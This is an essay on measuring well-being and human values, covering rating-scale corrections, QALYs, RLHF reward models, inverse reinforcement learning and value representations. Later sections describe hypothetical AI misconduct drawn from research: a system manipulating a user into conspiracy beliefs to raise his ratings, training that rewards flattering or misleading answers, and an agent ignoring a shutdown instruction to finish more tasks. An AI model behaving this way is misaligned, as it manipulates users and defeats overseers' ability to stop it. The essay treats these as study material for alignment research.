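Another way to correct for differences in scale use is to have everybody rate the same things. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 3,358 Americans to rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 100, and also to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on an invented map. Everyone saw the same pictures, so if their ratings differed systematically, they were probably using the scale differently.

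Suppose three circles get average ratings of 40, 50 and 60, and Anna rates them 30, 50 and 70. She spreads her answers twice as widely as the average person:

Anna's rating = 2 × average rating − 50.

If she rates her life satisfaction at 70, an average respondent who was equally satisfied would have said 60. Benjamin and colleagues found that such straight-line conversions fit their data well. Removing random errors and differences in scale use cut the variance in well-being between people by more than half. The links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income stayed about the same, but several of the links with anxiety changed.

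The conversion works only if people see the same circle, which they may not if some have brighter screens. They must also use the scale the same way for their own lives as for circles, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from one subject to another. They also tried short descriptions of situations, such as having a certain kind of memory or living with a certain amount of crime. People's ratings of these correlated much more strongly with their ratings of their own lives (0.39, against 0.12 for the pictures). The descriptions may capture more of the relevant scale use, or people may fill in missing details from their own lives, in which case they aren't all rating the same situation.

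The method was designed to compare different people at one time, but researchers could repeat it to follow one person. When 2,472 of the participants rated the same items again, typically seven weeks later, only about 55 per cent of the variance in how high they tended to rate things had persisted, so part of the reporting rule can drift within two months. Repeated calibration would detect a general drift like this, but it would probably miss what happened to Anna between 30 and 40. The best life she could imagine rose from 100 to 120, but that gives her no reason to see circles differently. Her ratings of them would stay the same, and we would wrongly conclude that her satisfaction had not changed either.

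### Asking about the past

A retrospective rating goes straight to the scale that matters. At 40, Anna says how satisfied she is now and how satisfied she was at 30. If she remembers her old state of 70 and measures it against today's best life of 120, she will say

10 × 70 / 120 = 5.8.

She rated that past state 7 at the time and rates it 5.8 now, so the difference must come from the scale. If the scale has only stretched, the factor is 7 / 5.8, or about 1.2, and today's 7 is worth about 8.4 on her old scale. If it has only shifted, the shift is about 1.2 points, and today's 7 is worth about 8.2. The extra question gives us a second equation, but there are three unknowns (the state, the stretch and the shift), so we still have to assume either no stretch or no shift.

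We also have to assume that Anna remembers how she felt. Easterlin thought that people instead recall their old circumstances and judge them by today's aspirations, so a woman who was content in a small flat at 30 will, at 40, suppose she was less satisfied then. She would also say 5.8, even if her scale hadn't changed. Vanier and colleagues describe a similar danger, which psychologists call an implicit theory of change. Someone who has taken a course expects to have improved, and if she hasn't, she may conclude that she used to be worse than she was.

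### Did Americans become more satisfied?

Prati and Senik applied the retrospective method to half a century of American surveys. In 1959 the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked people to imagine a ladder with "the best possible life for you" at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say where they stood now and where they had stood five years earlier. Pollsters repeated both questions, on and off, until 2008.

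The average rating rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, but most of the increase came when one series of surveys replaced another, and no series shows a clear trend. Yet in every survey people said that their lives had improved. In 1964, for example, people rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92 on average, but the average rating given in 1959 was 6.58.

Prati and Senik treat most of this gap as rescaling and add up the corrections for successive five-year periods. If the scale only stretched, the average American in 2008 stood at 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times the original level. If it only shifted, satisfaction roughly doubled. Income per person almost tripled over the same years, so Easterlin's puzzle largely disappears on either assumption.

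Much depends on how well people remember their earlier ratings. To estimate the error, Prati and Senik asked Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall where they had stood two weeks before. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points too low on average, and two weeks seemed too short for people to have changed how they used the scale. Prati and Senik assumed that the average error is as large after five years, because 557 people in Britain misremembered their income bracket by about the same amount after one year as after two. But income is easier to look up than satisfaction, and both intervals are shorter than five years. In the surveys, the gap between the original and the remembered rating was about three quarters of a point per five-year step. If memory error explained the whole gap, there would be no upward shift of the scale. Satisfaction still rose when Prati and Senik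 assumed errors of up to 0.6 points.

Prati and Senik's own earlier work gives reason to doubt people's memories of their happiness. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), they analysed four long-running surveys from the United States, France, Britain and Germany, with more than 60,000 adults. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people exaggerated their improvement, and unhappy people exaggerated their decline. Prati and Senik treated this kind of discrepancy as faulty memory, but their later paper treats it mainly as rescaling. If the error depends on how happy someone is now, a constant correction of 0.12 is too simple.

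This affects even the strongest cases for the new method. Ukrainians rated their lives as highly in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as they had in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered 2018 as much better, so the corrected series falls by almost two points. That fall is easier to believe than no change, and it shows that the correction doesn't always make the trend more positive. But if unhappy people exaggerate how much their lives have worsened, the corrected series would also overstate the fall.

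Prati and Senik also report that events such as marriage and unemployment explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the change in the corrected series as in the raw ratings. But people use such events to work out how they must have felt, which weakens this evidence. If someone remembers being unemployed last year and infers that she was unhappy, her corrected series will follow her employment record whether or not her feelings did.

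Prati and Senik say that using the raw ratings means assuming no rescaling, and using the corrected ones means assuming no adaptation. They consider both assumptions too extreme and think the truth probably lies in between. They don't claim to have ruled out the treadmill, and they would not conclude that American happiness really more than doubled. On their evidence, a smaller rise is plausible, but its size depends on a memory error that nobody has measured over five years.

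### When the values change too

In the German data that Prati and Senik used, having a child lowered reported satisfaction by 0.15 points. Correcting for a stretched scale turned this into a rise of 0.20 points, while correcting for a shifted scale left an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They add that a birth may also change what people think a good life consists of. If so, correcting the scale would not be enough, as with the driver after her crash.

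Some experiences teach us what something is like when we couldn't have learned it any other way, and some change what we care about most. Having a first child can do both, and it is the main example in the American philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that they would never go back. But they now have a vampire's tastes, and you can't imagine what they are talking about.

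To choose by expected utility, we need a number for each outcome. Paul argues that if the number depends on what the outcome would be like for us, we can't supply it before a transformative experience. The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that we can treat the missing number as one more thing we are uncertain about. If Anna thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth 3, its expected value is 6.5. She could base the chances on what other parents say.

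Paul worries that this would let statistics about strangers determine one of the most personal decisions of Anna's life. A more practical worry is that the statistics come from parents' own reports, and the German figures show that the result can change from negative to positive depending on how we treat the scale.

Even with a perfect forecast, Anna wouldn't know which values to use. She may not want children now but know that she would be delighted with them later. Paul suggests that she could choose based on whether she wants to find out what the new life and the new self would be like. That is a real consideration, but the choice would then depend on Anna's present curiosity, and her later self might have cared about something else.

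### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treats the decision a little like one that a group has to make. Each option gets a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves give it:

V = w₁ × past + w₂ × present + w₃ × future,

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose Anna is choosing between law and music again, and that either career would shape what she cares about:

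| | Law | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Anna at 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Anna now | 4 | 6 |
| Anna later, in the career she chose | 8 | 7 |

If she goes by her present values alone, she should choose music. If she gives 20 per cent of the weight to her present values and 80 per cent to her future ones, law scores 7.2 and music 6.8. If she then moves 10 per cent of the total weight from her future values to those she held at 15, music scores 7.0 and law 6.6.

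The formula requires values in a common unit, just as Bentham needed one for Anna and her neighbour. If law would lower the best life Anna can imagine from 100 to 80, her future 8 is worth only 6.4 on her present scale. With 80 per cent of the weight on the future, music would then score 6.8 and law 5.9. The comparison therefore has the same two unknowns as before, and Anna has yet to make one of the reports.

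Even if we solved that problem, we would still need to choose the weights. If we gave every year of life the same weight, a young woman's present values would count for almost nothing against those of the next sixty years. She would also have to take a pill that made her blissfully content to sort buttons for the rest of her life, since nearly all her later selves would be grateful for it.

We might instead give more weight to selves who resemble the present one. That deals with the pill case, but it also gives a future self less weight the more she has changed, even if she has grown wiser. Someone brought up to despise foreigners would have to discount the person he might become by living among them.

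We can't always rely on people who have tried both lives, though they may be the best placed to judge. No one can become a parent and then go back to being someone who never did, and addiction doesn't make an addict who has tried sobriety a better judge of it. How the change came about seems to matter. Most of us would trust values that someone acquired through experience and reflection more than values that came from a pill, an advertiser or an AI system that altered her preferences while learning them. But applying this test requires a value judgement about which ways of changing are good.

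It is also unclear how much weight a person's past values should get. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who means to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. In middle age he begs her. If she gives his earlier ideals no weight, she should let him keep the land. Many people feel that she owes something to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from her promise. But few would feel the same if the young man had planned to burn the harvest, so they may feel this because his ideals were good rather than because he held them first.

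The driver's insurer faces the same question when it asks how much the crash has harmed her. By her old weights she has lost 1.9 points, and by her new ones she has gained 0.9. The crash made her life worse if her old values count for more than about a third of the combined judgement, and better if they count for less. The insurer could know everything about her health, her friendships and her use of the scale and still not know which share is right.

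## What do methods of eliciting values recover, and what do they lose?

The insurer could avoid the problem with the driver's rating scale by asking her what she would trade. If she would give up three years of life to walk again, the insurer doesn't need to know what she means by a 7, because three years are the same length whatever she has got used to. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone values, and health economists often use trades like this one. Other procedures include having people estimate ratios, having them choose between pairs of options, and watching what they do.

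### Giving up years and risking death

Suppose Anna has developed chronic back pain. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks whether she would prefer ten more years with the pain or a shorter time in full health, and changes the shorter time until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at seven years, a year with back pain has a value of

7 / 10 = 0.7,

on a scale where a year in full health is 1 and being dead is 0. An operation that cured her for ten years would then gain 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, the unit that many health services use to compare treatments.

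The standard gamble uses risk instead. Anna can have ten years with back pain for certain, or a treatment that gives her ten healthy years with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The value of a year with back pain is the p at which she would be equally happy with either. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, with full health and death in place of the sunny and the rainy beach.

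The two methods can give different numbers for the same pain. Suppose Anna is as cautious about health as she was about enjoyment, and ranks gambles by the average square root of her QALYs. She accepts the treatment only if p is at least √0.7, or about 0.84. The operation then gains her 1.6 QALYs by the standard gamble and 3 by the time trade-off. If it costs 24,000 euros, each QALY costs 15,000 euros by the standard gamble and 8,000 by the time trade-off. That difference could decide whether a health service pays for the operation.

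The time trade-off doesn't depend on Anna's attitude to risk, but it assumes that she cares equally about every year. If each year matters 5 per cent less to her than the one before, her answer of seven years implies a value of about 0.75. Her answer may also have little to do with pain. The parent of a small child may refuse to give up any years, and the formula then gives her back pain a value of 1, the same as full health, because the method records how many years she would trade but not why.

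### How many times as valuable?

QALYs work as a common unit because health services mostly compare gains in health. A foundation choosing among a clinic, a law reform and a piece of research has no such unit. One proposal is to write relative value functions, computer programs that take any two items and estimate the ratio of their values, with an uncertainty range.

Suppose Anna would pay between 10 and 10,000 euros to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Avoiding a risk five times as large is then worth between about 50 and 50,000 euros. If we record only these two ranges, they overlap so much that the smaller risk might seem worse. But Anna is sure that the larger risk is about five times as bad, because her doubts about money affect both equally. A relative value function keeps that ratio. It also allows people who disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war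 to agree on how much more valuable one climate project is than another.

A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so people give only a few ratios and the program calculates the rest. If someone says that a clinic is worth three schools and a school is worth four libraries, the program calculates that a clinic is worth twelve libraries. The same person might say six if asked directly, but calculating the figure will never reveal this inconsistency.

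Ratios also require a meaningful zero, such as what would have happened without the project, and they are unstable near it. If one project's value might be slightly positive or slightly negative, dividing another project's value by it can give a very large positive or negative number. A ratio also doesn't show whether a given project does good or harm, so two people may agree that one project has twice the effect of another even if one thinks both projects help and the other thinks both do harm.

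### Which answer is better?

Most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to say how much better it is. Developers of AI systems use this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process. People compare a language model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

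The usual formula for turning choices into scores bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the rater picks the first answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. With scores of 102 and 101 it is the same, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, so only the difference between the scores matters. During training, each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability, calculated from the scores, of the rater's choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if she picks the first answer and 1.31 if she picks the second. The developers look for scores that minimise the total penalty.

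Since raters compare only answers to the same prompt, we could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction about which answer raters prefer. If an answer about tax scores 5 and a poem scores 3, the comparisons give us no reason to think that the tax answer is better of its kind. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that developers must either fix the level by a convention or use the scores only to compare answers. We also can't learn from the comparisons whether any of the answers is good, because two pieces of dangerous medical advice could score 2 and 1 or 102 and 101 and fit the comparisons equally well.

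Even the differences between scores measure how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. If 99 per cent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the scores differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. If only 73 per cent prefer a medical answer without a fatal error to one with it, because the others miss the error, the scores differ by about 1. The utilities that researchers fit to language models' choices have the same weakness.

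The formula also assumes that win rates are consistent across pairs. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C as often, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when real choices don't meet this assumption, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest overall, and pairs that raters saw more often count for more. The result therefore depends partly on which comparisons someone chose to collect. For example, the majority votes of Alan, Betty and Chico on their three snacks are circular. If we collect all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and predict a 50 per cent split for every pair, though each real vote was two to one.

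### When raters can't say "neither"

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers, A and B, and the form doesn't let them skip the question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that very different groups of people could produce this split:

| The raters | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, contradicts herself | Raters say "neither" if allowed |
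|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a preference that varies from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The scores for A and B are equal in every case, but a developer should respond differently to each. If the split is noise, she can ignore it. If it reflects two lasting camps, she might give different people different answers. If nobody prefers either, she may need to ask a better question. Collecting more votes of the same kind won't help her choose among these responses.

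She can detect lasting camps by asking the same people twice, and missing preferences by adding a "neither" button. Saravanan and colleagues prove that she needs both to distinguish all three cases, and they confirm this on simulated data. The proof assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either answer, but real raters may favour the longer answer or the one on the left. Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it to seem consistent. And "neither" can mean that the answers are equally good, that they are on a par, or that the rater won't judge such things.

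### The students who needed the grant

A rater's choice can also depend on facts that the reward model never receives, such as who she is or what instructions she was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for students from poorer families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

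Suppose 80 per cent are well off and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. On average, including the information is worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

But four out of five comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model scores that option higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. That difference would be the same even if poorer students gained 2,000 units. The fitted scores describe a typical student who would rather skip the information 80 per cent of the time, though no actual student has that preference.

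With more than two options, fitted scores follow a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. The rule ranks options by their Borda counts, where an option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks options this way, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation, which predates RLHF, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that others rediscovered it several times.

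Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, and if these were the only answers, A would have the higher score. But with C included, the counts are

A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7.

B now comes first, though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. C might be a slightly worse wording of B. Language models often produce near-copies like this, so the answer a reward model ranks highest can depend on how often an answer happens to appear. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

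A Borda count favours answers that few people reject over answers that some people love, which may be what we want from a public service. It also gives little weight to strong feelings, which harms the poorer students but helps us when the strong feelings belong to fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value when hidden context affects all options in the same random way. They also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. An average also needs the common unit that Bentham lacked, and we assumed one when we used the figures of 1 and 20.

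They suggested giving each answer a range of scores instead of one, so that a wide range would indicate disagreement. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model that information. When tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of the prompts. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13 per cent, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions.

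### Separating the raters

Later methods try to separate groups instead of averaging over them. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of reward functions, with weights that depend on the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's comparisons. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about sharing out humanitarian aid, combines several sets of weights according to recorded facts about the context. It argues against a single score because averaging over many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

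If each rater makes only one comparison, we can't distinguish two opposed camps from a crowd that doesn't care. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of types, under suitable assumptions about how people choose. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also reveal much more than asking them to pick the better of two. Recording how long they take may help too, since a quick choice can be a sign of a strong preference.

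Developers can also ask for other kinds of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models for simulated robots and cars on ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and judgements about general features of a situation. The judgements about features generally worked best. But a program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same methods would capture human values accurately.

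These methods still average over any context that nobody records and that a few comparisons don't reveal. For example, a separate reward function for Anna will average over the evenings when she was hungry and the evenings when she wasn't. And when one decision applies to everyone, such as how to divide a fixed aid budget, a model of each group's values doesn't determine how much weight each group should get.

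### Wanting the opposite

We could also skip the questions and watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. It usually assumes that people choose well apart from random mistakes. In the version that Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe, the probability of a choice c is proportional to

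e^(β × expected utility of c).

If β is 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably. For two options and a β of 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Tan and colleagues object that some of people's mistakes are systematic. If Anna forgets her umbrella every Monday because she leaves in a hurry, the formula can't represent forgetting, so its best explanation is that she likes getting wet on Mondays. The obvious remedy is to infer her biases along with her values.

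Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why behaviour alone can't tell us both. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

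p(R) = π.

Suppose we know Anna's policy completely, including that she makes lentil stew on Tuesdays. All of these pairs fit it:

| What Anna wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| A cheap, pleasant dinner | Sensibly, with some ordinary human errors |
| An expensive, unpleasant dinner | By doing what a sensible person would do who wanted the reverse |
| Nothing | By doing what she does regardless of her wants |
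| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |

For any reward function, some planner would produce Anna's behaviour. Watching her for longer can't help, because we have assumed we already know everything she would do.

Scientists often use Occam's razor, preferring the simplest of the theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair has to contain enough information to generate Anna's behaviour. The bottom two rows of the table need hardly anything more, since we can write them by adding a line or two to a program for her behaviour. The sensible pair must also specify her biases and how strong each one is, so it is probably longer. We get the woman who wants the opposite by putting minus signs, which cancel out, in front of both the reward and the planner, so she is almost exactly as simple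 as the sensible Anna.

One weakness of the argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, and they argue that the sensible pair is more complex but don't prove it. Even so, the minus signs add little to a program's length in any ordinary language, and reversing someone's values is about as bad a mistake as we could make.

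People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. When Anna reaches for the glass of solvent, people infer that she thinks it is water. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption would rule out the interpretation that Anna is skilfully defeating her own purposes.

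We can also use other evidence about people, such as research on memory or what Anna says when we ask her. But talking is behaviour too, and an Anna who wanted the opposite of what her behaviour suggests would still tell us she loves her stew. Her words count as evidence only if we assume that people are usually sincere. That assumption is reasonable, and a few others like it rule out the far-fetched interpretations.

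Harder cases remain open. If Anna chooses as Allais did, we can attribute her choice to a bias in her planner or to a dislike of regret in her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. To separate Anna's values from her mistakes here, we need a view about what it is reasonable to care about.

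### Changing the person who answers

A survey that gets Anna's values wrong generally doesn't change them, but a system that talks to her every day may. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary AI system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he rates being exposed at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a believer and rates further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, exposing him every round gives a total of −100 after the first round, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has at least three rounds.

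More accurate measurement doesn't help here, because Bob's later ratings are sincere and the system predicts them correctly. Improving its predictions of how he will change also makes it better at finding changes that make him easy to please.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's possible values a system should serve, and found a flaw in each. Five of them are:

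| Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Changing him pays if he then stays easier to please for long enough |
| Bob's at the end | Changing him can pay even in a single round |
| Bob's at the start | The system may hold him to views he would have outgrown |
| Bob's as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help him improve on that, and may still influence him badly |
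| Those of every Bob he could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as being left alone | The system may have to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to serving the values a person ends up with, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. Training can therefore reward answers that flatter or mislead them. Serving someone's original values isn't always safe either. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he hates it.

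We can't tell from ratings alone whether someone has been taught or corrupted. We might say that Bob's original values should count because the system corrupted him. But if the same ratings came from a reluctant pupil whose teacher got her to practise the piano until she loved it, many people would say that her later values should count.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from how they would have developed under a baseline. Suppose Bob would choose conspiracy videos 10 per cent of the time under the baseline, but with the system he chooses them 12, 15 and 19 per cent of the time in three successive weeks. If we measure the shift in percentage points, 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 points count towards the limit on the total shift.

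A budget of 20 would stop the system before it made Bob a committed believer, but it could also stop the piano teacher. The main concern in *Constructive Alignment* is large or rapid shifts that leave people worse off. To recognise those, we again need to know which of Bob's values to judge by. The baseline is also hard to establish. If Bob and all his friends have used such systems since childhood, nobody can observe what he would have wanted without them.

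## Can values be written down in a richer form than a single number?

A reward model gives each answer one number, which makes it easy to choose between answers by picking the highest. But the number doesn't show why an answer scored well or when its score should change. Researchers have proposed several forms that keep more of this information. Anyone who uses one has to ask whether it is still enough to decide a particular case, and who supplies the judgement it leaves out.

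### Several numbers for each option

The employer with two candidates could keep each one's productivity and teamwork scores separate, as (8, 3) and (4, 8), instead of adding them up. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that machines that assist people need to represent values in this way. The paper studies a game in which a robot tries to serve a person's values but has to learn them from her choices. The robot can carry out its own plan, do nothing or let her decide.

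Suppose the employer must choose between the two candidates repeatedly. She has no fixed weight for productivity, so each time she uses whichever weight comes to mind. These weights average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first candidate wins only if the weight is above 5/9, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will infer that she prefers the second candidate and makes a mistake 13 per cent of the time. If it is also certain that she prefers the second candidate, it will expect to do better by hiring that candidate itself than by asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about what a person wants never lets her decide if her choices look error-prone. The employer's choices look error-prone only because she wasn't allowed to say that she preferred neither candidate.

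If the robot stores two utilities and the employer may decline to choose, letting her decide is at least as good as any other action, provided she makes no mistakes about either utility. If she does make mistakes, the robot has a reason to ask her only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and that uncertainty is not always reason enough.

Two scores settle a case only when one candidate is at least as good as the other on both. *The Specification Trap* objects that keeping the scores separate only postpones the weighing, because a system that has to act must use a hidden weight, pick arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and people can't keep up if there are too many decisions. But people can sometimes make one judgement that covers many cases, as policymakers do when they choose a rule for allocating livers.

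### Goods that no amount can outweigh

We can also put the numbers in order of priority. Suppose an AI system should shut down when told to, and should otherwise finish as many tasks as it can. We could give it 100 points for obeying a shutdown instruction and 30 for each task. But if it can finish four more tasks by ignoring the instruction, it gains 120 points and loses only 100. A larger bonus would take more tasks to outweigh, but some number would always be enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 60, so the system would have no reason to finish a second task.

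A lexicographic utility avoids both problems by ordering options as a dictionary orders words. It compares their first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. If the first number is 1 for obeying and 0 for disobeying, then (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 60) beats (1, 30). Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because they violate the Archimedean condition that lengths satisfy.

Benavoli and colleagues want a system that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown against a person's wishes. They assume that there are finitely many options and that if the person prefers A to B, she does not also prefer B to A, and any third option is worse than A or better than B. They also assume that her preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. Under these assumptions, they prove that the system can always behave as they want only if the value of shutting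 down depends on what the person has asked for. A two-level lexicographic utility can represent this.

The paper's title says that safety "requires" lexicographic utilities, which is a little too strong. For a finite list of options, the paper's formula shows that a large enough bonus gives the same ranking. We need the lexicographic form only if there is no limit to how many tasks could be weighed against safety.

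A lexicographic utility gives an answer in almost any case, but the top level may determine too many of those answers. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot can't drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think a lexicographic ordering works better for shutdown, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Whoever orders the levels must be confident that nothing on a lower level could ever outweigh a higher one.

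### Fairness in two communities

When we use any of these numbers, we assume that we already know what we are scoring. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a branching diagram, with an abstract word such as "fairness" at the top, narrower ideas of fairness below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each item has an importance, from −1 to 1 in the paper's example, and the importance of a general idea is the average importance of the items directly below it.

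One example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who asked for help and never offered any. A group that supported older people rejected this idea, since many of its members could only ask for help. This group understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

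Suppose Rosa asks for help twelve times and never offers any. In the mothers' group, she violates the condition that nobody should ask for more help than she offers. In the older people's group, that condition has an importance of 0, so her requests don't count against her. An even division of work has an importance of 0.9 there, so the group does badly if one volunteer handles all twelve requests.

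Osman and d'Inverno then imagine that the mothers adopt the second condition too. If give and take has an importance of 1 and is half satisfied, and the division of work has an importance of 0.5 and is 90 per cent satisfied, the group's fairness score is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

The result is still a single number, but anyone who disagrees with it can see which condition or importance to dispute. The scores of two groups aren't directly comparable, because with these importances even a group that satisfied both conditions perfectly would score only 0.75.

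Explicit conditions also make mistakes easier to find. In the paper's formula, give and take is balanced when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, which rewards people for asking for more than they give. The surrounding text shows that Osman and d'Inverno meant the opposite. A reader can spot this error in a line of algebra, but a computer would apply the formula as written.

The users judge what fairness means, and engineers turn that judgement into conditions, which may need revising later. For example, if the app counts only the jobs people have done, a volunteer whom nobody ever picks will lose the right to ask for help, so counting offers may be fairer. Nobody could have worked out from the mothers' diagram alone that the older people's group would need a different rule.

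### What do people pay attention to?

Someone who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious or may be giving in to her family, and a ranking of her preferences would look the same either way. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore call for "thick models of value", which have enough structure to separate people's values from habits, social pressure and passing wants. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone should say. Under a thick model, something might count as a value only if it is part of living well, or only if it improves on a value the person held before. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, and their main case study is an earlier experiment.

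For that experiment, reported in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three questions. A Christian girl asked whether to have an abortion, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone else asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

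A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask about choices they had made or people they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. One participant's criterion was whether the answer would help a girl find people in her life with more experience. A card leaves out anything that matters only as a means. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you check that it is open, but whether you can have an intimate conversation there reveals more about what you value. About 97 per cent of participants got a card.

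Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was really important about the other, or balance it against something else. When most participants agreed that a change had made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

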